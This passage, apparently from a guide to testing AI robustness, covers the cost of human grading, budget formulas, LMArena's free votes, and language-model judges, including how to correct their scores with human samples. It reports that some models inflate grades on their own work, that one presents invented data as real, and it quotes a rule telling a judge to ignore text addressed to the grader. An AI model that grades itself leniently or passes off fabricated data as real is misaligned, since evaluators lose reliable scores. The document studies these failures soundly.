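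**A model can help graders** by criticising an answer, writing test cases for a program, or arguing against another model while the grader listens to both. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of these methods hadn't tried them on subtle, misleading errors. The helping model may also have the same blind spots as the one under test. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one automatic judge made 92 errors on a set of health questions, and three language models repeated its wrong verdict 56 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. Graders should therefore record a verdict before they see the model's comments, so that testers can count how many errors the comments help graders catch and how many correct verdicts they lead graders to change.

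## What human grading costs

The price of a human-graded test depends mainly on how long each grade takes and what the graders earn. Published prices for a single human judgement range from less than half a cent to almost $400.

### The cost formula

cost = prompts × answers per prompt × models × graders per answer × time per grade × hourly pay + recruitment, training and quality checks

If testers also have people answer the prompts to check how difficult they are, they must pay those people for writing the answers and pay for as much extra grading as another model would require.

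The test with letters about household bills and farm tenancies needed 600 grades (200 × 1 × 1 × 3). The table shows what those grades might cost with crowd workers and with specialists in consumer and tenancy law. All the rates are assumptions.

| | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time per grade | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Hourly pay | $15 | $150 |
| Price per grade | $0.75 | $50 |
| 600 grades | $450 | $30,000 |
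| Training | $150 (20 people, half an hour) | $1,800 (6 people, 2 hours) |
| 60 extra grades on check answers | $45 | $3,000 |
| Recruiter's or platform's fee (one third) | $215 | $11,600 |
| Total | $860 | $46,400 |

Experts cost 54 times as much as crowd workers, because they earn ten times the hourly pay and read more slowly. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 12 to 20 per cent takes about 650 prompts. Grading each prompt once would cost roughly $490 with crowd workers and $32,500 with experts, before overheads.

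Crowd grading costs more than the advertised price if testers pay for work they can't use. In the study of the pronoun "they", more than half of the work was discarded. A tester who paid for all the work and discarded the same share would pay more than twice the advertised price for each usable grade.

### Reported times and pay

Grading is cheapest when the grader only has to recognise something. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) studies how to check explanations of what parts of a neural network respond to. It paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 6 cents to rate 15 images, or 0.4 cents per image.

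Checking short answers against a key costs a little more. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models are really sensitive to the wording of a prompt or only appear so because scoring programs are rigid. Three students each marked 3,600 answers as right or wrong, for a total of 10,800 labels. Each student spent about six hours and received a $75 gift card, which comes to about six seconds and two cents per label.

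Those students had an unusually easy job because they saw the correct answer next to the model's, half the datasets were multiple-choice, and every question appeared with 12 different wordings. Their department capped the payment at $75, so it isn't a market price. If each answer had taken two minutes to read and judge, the 10,800 labels would have required 360 hours and cost $4,500 at the same hourly rate.

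At the other extreme, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing which answers people should grade, gives a figure of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. The figure comes from *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same first author. In that study, 13 oncologists read the notes of 121 lung cancer patients and traced the right path through a treatment guideline. The notes averaged about 55,000 characters, and each patient took 46.5 minutes. At $500 an hour, that is $387.50 per patient.

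The $500 hourly rate comes from one project, not a survey of what oncologists charge. The researchers obtained the work through a contractor, so the rate may include the contractor's margin. The total is also uncertain. Including second readings of 11 patients' notes, there were 132 readings, which would take about 102 hours and cost about $51,000. But *CancerGUIDE* also mentions more than 130 hours of specialist work, which would cost at least $65,000. The second readings were useful because they showed that the two oncologists chose the same final treatment for only 7 of the 11 patients.

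*Metric Match* applies the $500 hourly rate to a different set of medical texts and assumes that each grade takes five minutes. Avoiding 25 grades would then save 25 × 1/12 × $500 = $1,041.67. This figure is an illustration, and nobody actually saved that sum.

Press reports suggest lower rates for other professions. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for AI training. TechCrunch reported that month that Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, paid up to $200 an hour. Much of this work is producing training material rather than grading, but a tester who needs expert graders has to compete for the same people.

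Each of *GDPval*'s 1,980 comparisons takes over an hour. At $150 an hour, they would cost about $300,000 per model, so most university groups could not afford a test like it.

### More prompts or more graders

Once testers know how many grades they can afford, they have to decide how to divide them. With N prompts and K graders for each answer, the variance of the average grade is approximately

variance = (prompt variance / N) + (grading variance / NK)

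Prompt variance measures how much the true quality of the answers differs from prompt to prompt. Grading variance measures how far individual grades stray from that true quality. Suppose both are 1 and the budget covers 1,000 grades:

| | From prompts | From grading | Total variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, graded once | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| 200 prompts, graded five times | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.077 |

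Both plans use 1,000 grades, so the grading part is the same. The second plan has a fifth as many prompts, which makes the prompt part five times as large. To match the first plan's precision with five graders per answer, the testers would need 600 prompts and 3,000 grades.

Under this formula, grading more prompts once each is always better than grading fewer prompts repeatedly, as long as extra prompts are free. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt for comparisons with two possible outcomes, but that result holds only for large enough budgets and under particular assumptions. In *Beyond Top Activations*, using one or two graders per image gave the lowest expected error for most budgets.

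Prompts are not free if an expert has to write them. If a prompt and its answer cost c to produce and each grade costs g, the best number of graders per answer is

K = √[(grading variance / prompt variance) × (c / g)]

If the variances are equal, a prompt costs $200 and a grade costs $50, then K is 2. When the supply of prompts is fixed, as with the ten problems in each *First Proof* batch, the only ways to spend extra money on more grades are to add graders or have the model answer each problem again.

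### When one grader per answer is not enough

The formula is correct only if grading errors are unrelated from one prompt to the next, but a strict grader is strict on every answer she reads. If strictness has a variance of 0.25 between graders and five people grade 200 answers each, strictness adds 0.25/5 = 0.05 to the variance of the average, 25 times the 0.002 in the table. With 100 people grading ten answers each, it adds only 0.0025. Even a test with one grader per answer should therefore use many graders. Differences in strictness add less error to the generalisation gap than to the averages, as long as each grader sees equal numbers of familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts.

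One grade per answer also can't show how much graders agree. A sensible compromise is to grade every answer once and a random subset of the answers from both sets of prompts two or three times. Deciding whether a particular answer is safe to send to a customer requires several graders for that answer, because a good average over 1,000 other prompts doesn't protect against a wrong verdict on this one.

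Some recent studies recommend far more graders than this. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, when the total number of grades is fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed result after accounting for the same people grading many items.

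The researchers used existing collections of human ratings, including DICES, in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, and a set of social media comments rated for toxicity in batches of 20. From these ratings they simulated two models. Model A's responses were a fresh sample of human ratings, and model B's were similar but with 30 per cent changed at random. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably show that A was better.

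They used eight measures, including the two in the table below. One is whether a model's most common response matches the majority's verdict, and the other is how closely the spread of its responses matches the spread of human opinion. The table gives the total number of ratings needed, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets.

| | Majority verdict | Spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
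| Toxicity, ignoring that graders share batches | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |
| Toxicity, allowing for it | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |
| DICES, ignoring that graders rate many items | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) |
| DICES, allowing for it | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |

Pandita and colleagues found that one rating per comment was best for estimating the majority verdict on toxic comments, but the total number of ratings required rose fivefold once they accounted for shared batches. The exact factor is uncertain because they tried only nine widely spaced budgets. Measuring the spread of opinion took many more graders per item. On DICES, the best plan was 100 graders for each of ten conversations.

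Ten prompts would be far too few to estimate a generalisation gap reliably. The simulated models all responded to the same items, so differences in difficulty largely cancelled out, but a generalisation gap compares two different sets of prompts. The simulated models were also resampled human ratings, which may vary differently from a real model's answers.

Using many graders per item makes sense when the goal is to measure disagreement. For example, a developer may want to know whether older and younger people differ over what counts as an offensive answer. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that about 20 graders per item were enough to measure such disagreement between groups, and that adding more improved the estimate very little.

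### Free votes on public leaderboards

LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, doesn't pay its graders, so the hourly pay in the cost formula is zero. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In return, the visitor uses the models for free. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Chiang and colleagues, reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people by January 2024. At 75 cents each, those votes would have cost $180,000. The operators still have to pay to run the website, and someone has to pay for the models' computing time.

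Most votes are also on a new prompt, which is the efficient way to divide a grading budget. Because people ask about whatever they like, the prompts cover more topics than a small team could think of.

However, testers who rely on visitors' votes give up control of the prompts. Nobody has sorted the prompts into familiar and unfamiliar, and the mix changes as visitors come and go. A tester could pick out the votes on a rare subject afterwards and see how a model's win rate changes, but a win rate can't show whether both models got worse. There is also no rubric, and voters don't have to know the subject. Someone may well ask a medical question because she doesn't know the answer. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with expert graders' choices on a sample of prompts, but that doesn't establish how well voters judge answers to specialist questions.

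*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, accused the site of favouring large developers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which results to publish. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Some of the contributors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

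Picking the highest-rated of many versions inflates its score, even if all the versions are equally good. If each version's rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions will be rated about 20 points too high on average. Votes cast after its release would gradually reduce this error.

The paper's finding about training matters more for robustness. As Singh and colleagues increased the share of the site's data in a model's fine-tuning mixture, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of prompts taken from the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena's operators objected that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the experiment involved no human votes, and they disputed some of the paper's figures. They also replied that any developer may test as many versions as it likes, and that it makes no sense to publish scores for models the public can't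 use.

The experiment shows that developers can train towards the kinds of prompts visitors send, though the operators are right that it doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. When a developer fine-tunes on plenty of data from these visitors, the leaderboard's prompts are in-distribution for its model, so a high rank is weak evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar requests.

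### When models write faster than experts can read

Volunteers can't solve the problem when only a few specialists can judge an answer. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, and very few people are qualified to check that proof.

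Many of the manuscripts come with formal proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Even when there is a formal proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the manuscript. A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or worth having.

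If two mathematicians graded each manuscript, as in the smaller panels for *First Proof*, there would be 1,444 reviews. Assuming ten hours per review, the grading would take 14,440 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person, and cost about $2.2 million at $150 an hour. A large company could afford that, but few people understand a given problem, they have other work to do, and higher pay wouldn't quickly increase their number.

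Grading a random sample takes less time than grading all 722 manuscripts. Reviewing 100 manuscripts twice each would take 2,000 hours and give an estimate of the share with serious errors to within about 10 percentage points. It would not identify which of the other 622 have serious errors.

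## Using language models as judges in place of people

A model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, costs far less than an expert. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven recent models grade projects that each contained code and usually a paper of several thousand words. The models did more than 4,000 gradings, at roughly 10 cents each. At that price, testers could grade the answers to thousands of prompts. But a judge that is accurate on familiar prompts and too generous on out-of-distribution (OOD) ones would hide the drop in quality that a robustness test is meant to measure.

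### What a judge receives and returns

The judge's input is an ordinary prompt that contains the original request, the answer to be graded and the grading instructions, often with a rubric and sometimes with a reference answer. For a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two answers, and the judge picks one instead of giving a score.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, used a simple setup in which a language model judge received a question, an answer and a rubric. The rubric covered correctness, instruction following, completeness, clarity and any limits on the writing, and described what each range of scores meant. The judge returned a whole number from 0 to 100.

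Alexander's more elaborate prompt required the judge to score 26 criteria, cite a passage to justify each score and explain every lost mark. The judge returned the scores in a fixed format, and an ordinary program added them up. Another program had already run the project's code and supplied a record of what worked. The judge also had to ignore any text in the project addressed to the grader, such as a request for full marks.

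A reward model, like the one trained on contractors' preferences for InstructGPT, is a more specialised judge. It gives each answer a single score, and the answer with the higher score counts as the better one.

Small changes to a judge's prompt can change its grades a great deal. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested judges on two computer-science exams. When they removed the reference solution from one inexpensive Gemini model's prompt, its grades went from 1.8 points too low to 3.3 points too high, out of 35. They also told judges to be harsh and never give partial credit for a task that didn't run correctly. On the first exam, this raised the error of 14 of the 17 open-weight models to more than three times the usual difference between two human graders. Three of them gave almost every student zero. The instructions should therefore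 be the same for both sets of answers, as with human graders.

### Evidence that judges can match people

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. One task was to decide whether a text was about taxes, and another was to decide whether it contained negative campaigning. For each study, the three researchers and 13 language models separately labelled the same 100 texts using the same written rules. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. The table leaves out the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse.

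| | Between people | Between a model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks on which people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks on which people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched one researcher 89 per cent of the time when the other two agreed about a text, and 66 per cent when they disagreed. Clearer rules helped both people and models. After Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague set of rules, agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that level.

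This is good evidence that a recent model can apply a yes-or-no rule about as consistently as an attentive person. It is weaker evidence about grading, because deciding whether a speech mentions taxes is much easier than deciding whether a page of legal advice is right. The researchers had no practice round and didn't discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5 helped write the rules and was one of the models tested, which may have favoured the models a little. However, the main findings held on three studies that kept their original rules.

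In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues trained a judge for a harder task, comparing pieces of professional work as experts would. The judge agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. This gap is larger than it looks, because two graders choosing at random would agree about half the time if there were no ties. The judge was therefore about 16 points above chance, and the experts about 21. The judge is faster and cheaper than expert grading, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute and still recommend using experts.

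The best judges in Habibullah and colleagues' study did better still. Two people had marked every script in the first exam, taken by 570 students, and their totals differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average. Gemini 3 Flash differed from the average of the two human marks by only 1.64 points. This comparison favours the judge, because an average of two marks contains less error than either mark alone. If graders' errors are independent, roughly normal and equally large, a third person would differ from the average by about

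2.61 × √(1.5 / 2) = 2.26 points

Gemini 3 Flash is still clearly better than that. GPT-5.5's best result, 2.25, is about as good as a third human grader. Habibullah and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a direct comparison. With ordinary instructions, the 17 open-weight models had errors of 2.85 to 7.49 points.

### Consistent grades that are wrong

A language model can score answers consistently and still disagree with people. Tiwari had nine people and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers written by a version of GPT-2. Each model scored every answer three times. Llama gave identical scores all three times for 97 per cent of the answers and Qwen for 92 per cent, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. On a 100-point scale, Llama scored answers an average of 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen 10 points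 higher.

Both judges date from 2024, and GPT-2 is far weaker than any model a tester would study now. The human graders also agreed unusually closely for open-ended answers, with an average correlation of 0.97. Newer judges can still be consistent without being accurate. A judge mostly repeats its errors when asked again, so averaging several of its scores does little to improve them.

Some judges also give higher scores to their own work. In Alexander's study, the score a model gave its own final project was about 9 percentage points higher on average than the score from the other six models. The difference was 37 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna scored their own work 1 to 7 points *lower* than the others did. Much of this may be general leniency or strictness, because the models that overrated their own projects also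 tended to give everyone high scores. A tester can separate the two:

self-preference = (judge's score − other judges' score, on the judge's own work) − (judge's score − other judges' score, on everyone else's work)

If a judge scores its own work 10 points higher than the other judges do, and everyone else's work 6 points higher, its self-preference is 4 points.

A constant preference of 4 points would not affect the generalisation gap. The greater danger in a robustness test is that a model may not recognise its own mistakes. Haiku 4.5 often presented invented data as real. Opus 5.5 gave its first submissions an average of 2 per cent and GPT-6 Sol gave them 0 per cent, but Haiku itself gave them 54 per cent. When Alexander planted invented data in another project, Haiku gave it full marks and the other six judges gave it zero. Likewise, a model that doesn't know the notice period for a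 farm tenancy is a poor judge of its own letter about the tenancy.

The stronger judges missed errors too. Opus 5.5 gave a project 82 per cent both before and after Alexander replaced its main result with a wrong one. The rubric spreads 108 points over 26 criteria, so even a careful grader might have deducted only a few points. But the unchanged score suggests that the judge overlooked the error.

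A judge may also rank answers well but grade them by a different standard from people. On 56 real student projects, Opus 5.5's marks correlated at 0.74 with those of teaching assistants, the highest of the seven judges, but were 41 points lower on average. The assistants may have been lenient, and the judges had no record of whether the students' code ran. Still, the gap between Opus's average on one set of prompts and a human average on another would be meaningless.

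### Whether accuracy carries over to unfamiliar prompts

An early test of judges on OOD material used a small reward model. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, had it predict which of two summaries people had preferred. The reward model had trained on English texts, so they translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy was:

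| | English prompts | Translated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English summaries | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Translated summaries | 65.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so translating both removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. The bottom right figure matters most for a robustness test, because an unfamiliar request usually gets an unfamiliar kind of answer. The small effect of translating only the prompts isn't very reassuring, because accuracy also fell surprisingly little when LeVine and colleagues made the prompts completely random in another experiment. This suggests that the reward model's scores depended little on whether a summary matched its source.

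The reward model's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. The average difference between the two grew from about 15 to 20 percentage points when the summaries were in another language. These results cover one old model and one kind of change. The human preferences came from the English originals, so some of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because translation changed which summary was better.

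Evidence about newer judges is less direct. LENS had no human grades to check its GPT-4o judge against. Kirk and colleagues' GPT-4 judge matched human preferences somewhat less often on news articles than on Reddit posts. Nakamura and colleagues included one concept they expected to be rare in training data, treating climate change as a security threat, but it applied to fewer than 14 of the 100 texts, so a few labels could change the result considerably.

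In the closest recent test, *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University. For each model, they used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts, then tested that prompt on the rest. The highest weighted kappa with the official marks was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester. A tester who had checked the judges only at Cambridge would have overestimated their agreement with the official marks at the other two universities.

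The models may agree less with the official marks in Manchester partly because marking there is less consistent. Each assignment had only one official mark, and even a perfect judge would agree less with inconsistent marks. Relying on a single mark also makes it hard to tell how many mistakes the three models shared. All three were on the same side of the official mark for 63 per cent of assignments, compared with 19 per cent if their errors had been unrelated, but when an official mark is too low, three accurate models will all appear too generous.

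The models also squeezed marks towards the middle. Averaged across models, they marked assignments with official marks below 50 about 12 points too high and First-class assignments (70 or more) about 12 points too low. Some of this would happen with any judge, since very high and very low marks from people are partly luck, but the models' marks were also less spread out than people's at every university. In a robustness test, this squeezing could shrink the measured generalisation gap.

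The difference between Cambridge and Nottingham was nearly the same by the models' combined marks (about 4.6 points) as by the official marks (4.8 points). However, the prompts told each model how common each grade was at the relevant university. A tester with a new set of OOD answers doesn't have those figures until people have graded some of the answers.

Results on Habibullah and colleagues' second exam, in machine learning, were more mixed. Across the 17 open-weight models, accuracy on the first exam was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on the second (−0.07). The instruction to be harsh improved none of these models on the first exam but improved seven on the second, where many had been too generous. On both exams, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had smaller errors than the usual difference between two human graders. More capable judges may therefore be better at staying accurate on a new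 exam, but the change here was fairly mild because both exams involved code and came with reference solutions.

The choice of judge can reverse a finding about robustness. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, varied the writing style of patients' questions and had small models judge whether each answer advised seeking medical care. On one chatbot's answers, OLMo 2 found this advice more often when the questions lacked detail, while Qwen2.5 found it less often. Both differences were statistically significant. Without human grades, readers cannot tell which judge was right.

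### Correcting the judge with human grades

Testers can have the judge grade every answer and people grade a random sample, then use the sample to correct the judge's average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

Suppose a judge passes 80 per cent of 2,000 answers. People grade 200 of them and pass 70 per cent, while the judge passes 79 per cent of the same 200. The corrected pass rate is 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.79) = 0.71.

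The judge's errors on a random sample are, on average, the same as its errors on the whole set, so the correction doesn't require an accurate judge. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, grading more answers with the judge makes the estimate more precise without adding bias. The improvement has a limit, however, which is clear from the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). For pass-or-fail grades, it amounts to

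variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here n is the number of answers the judge grades, p is the share it passes, m is the number people grade, d is the share on which the judge and people disagree, and b is the average difference between their grades. The formula assumes the two groups of answers do not overlap, but it is close enough when one is a small part of the other.

In the example, suppose the judge passed 24 answers that people failed and failed 6 that people passed. Then d is 0.15, b is 0.09 and the standard error is 0.028. The 200 human grades alone would give a standard error of 0.032. People would have to grade about 266 answers to match the corrected estimate, so the judge's 2,000 grades replace about 66 human ones.

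A worse judge can make the estimate less precise than human grades alone would. If the judge disagreed with people on 60 of the 200 answers, with the same pass rates, the standard error would be 0.039, and the testers would do better to ignore the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that corrected judge grades are more precise than human grades alone only under some conditions.

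### Why each set needs its own correction

For a robustness test, the judge's errors matter only if they differ between the two sets of prompts:

judge's gap = true gap + error on familiar prompts − error on OOD prompts

Suppose people would pass 80 per cent of the answers to familiar prompts and 70 per cent of the answers to OOD prompts, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the model judge's pass rate is 2 points too high on familiar prompts and 9 points too high on OOD prompts, it passes 82 and 79 per cent. Its gap is 3 points, which is 7 points too small.

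The testers need a random human-graded sample from each set, because they have to subtract 0.02 from one average and 0.09 from the other. Pooling the grades would give them a single correction for both. If people graded equal numbers from both sets, the judge would appear too generous by 0.055 overall, and subtracting 0.055 from both averages gives 0.765 and 0.735, which are still 0.03 apart. A correction estimated only on familiar prompts would also leave the gap at 0.03.

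Estimating two corrections adds uncertainty. If each corrected average has a standard error of 0.028, the gap between them has a standard error of 0.04. A gap of 0.10 then has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.18, which is still imprecise after 400 human grades. If the budget is tight, testers should take more of the human grades from the set where the judge and people disagree more, which will often be the OOD set.

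The method also depends on several assumptions:

- People grade a random sample of each set. If they skip the letters they find hard, the correction applies only to the rest.
- The judge's version and prompt stay the same throughout, and nobody has used the sample to tune them.
- The answers are reasonably independent. Twenty letters from one template provide much less information than twenty different ones.
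- The human grades are valid. If people overlook fluent errors about farm tenancies, the corrected average will overlook them too.

Earlier work found that when there were very few human grades, using them to correct a judge's scores could give worse estimates than using the human grades alone. Partly for this reason, *evalstats*, a statistics program described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), requires at least 15 human grades. In about 3.7 million simulated trials, its tests kept false alarms near the intended rate even when several judge biases occurred together. Estimates from only 15 grades are still imprecise, however. If the true pass rate is 70 per cent, an estimate from 15 human grades alone has a standard error of 12 percentage points, and adding an ordinary judge would not reduce that by much.

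### How many human grades a judge can save

A weight w on the judge's grades prevents a poor judge from doing harm:

corrected average = human average on the sample + w × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

With w = 1 this is the earlier formula, and with w = 0 it ignores the judge. If the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers, the variance is

(V_h − 2wC + w²V_j) / m

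where V_h and V_j are the variances of the human and judge's grades and C is their covariance. The best weight is C/V_j, which reduces the variance to V_h(1 − r²)/m, where r is the correlation between the two kinds of grade. So the largest share of human grades that a judge can save is r². In the example with 200 human grades, r is 0.63 and the limit is 39 per cent.

The same rule gives a rough idea of what judges in published tests could save:

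| Judge and material | Correlation with human grades | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander: Claude Opus 5.5, student projects | 0.74 | 55% |
| Corsi and colleagues: three models combined, Cambridge | 0.68 | 46% |
| Corsi and colleagues: three models combined, Manchester | 0.39 | 15% |
| Tiwari: Qwen2.5-7B, answers from GPT-2 | 0.34 | 12% |

Corsi and colleagues' figures are rank correlations, so the savings estimated from them are approximate. Even with the best judge in the table, testers would still need nearly half the human grades. A harsh judge such as Opus 5.5 can be useful, because the correction removes its 41-point difference from the teaching assistants. The figures for Cambridge and Manchester suggest that a judge that saves 46 per cent of the human grades on familiar prompts may save much less on OOD ones.

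Other methods reduce the human work needed to check a judge. In *Metric Match*, Unell and colleagues draw 20 random samples and measure how closely the judge agrees with other models on each sample and on the full set. People then grade the sample whose level of agreement is closest to that of the full set. On 15 datasets, this needed 32.5 per cent fewer human grades than a single random sample. The method estimates how well the judge agrees with people, not the average quality of the answers. Because the chosen sample isn't purely random, the correction may be biased if testers reuse that sample for it.

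A corrected average doesn't show which answers are bad. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people review the cases that several models disagree on, since those tend to divide people too. This is a sensible way to find unclear rubrics and borderline answers, but it won't catch errors that every judge misses. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the three models agreed with each other most at Manchester, where they agreed least with the official marks. Testers should therefore review disputed answers in addition to the random sample. A firm that sends out advice on farm tenancies still needs someone who knows the subject to check the letters that all the judges agree on.
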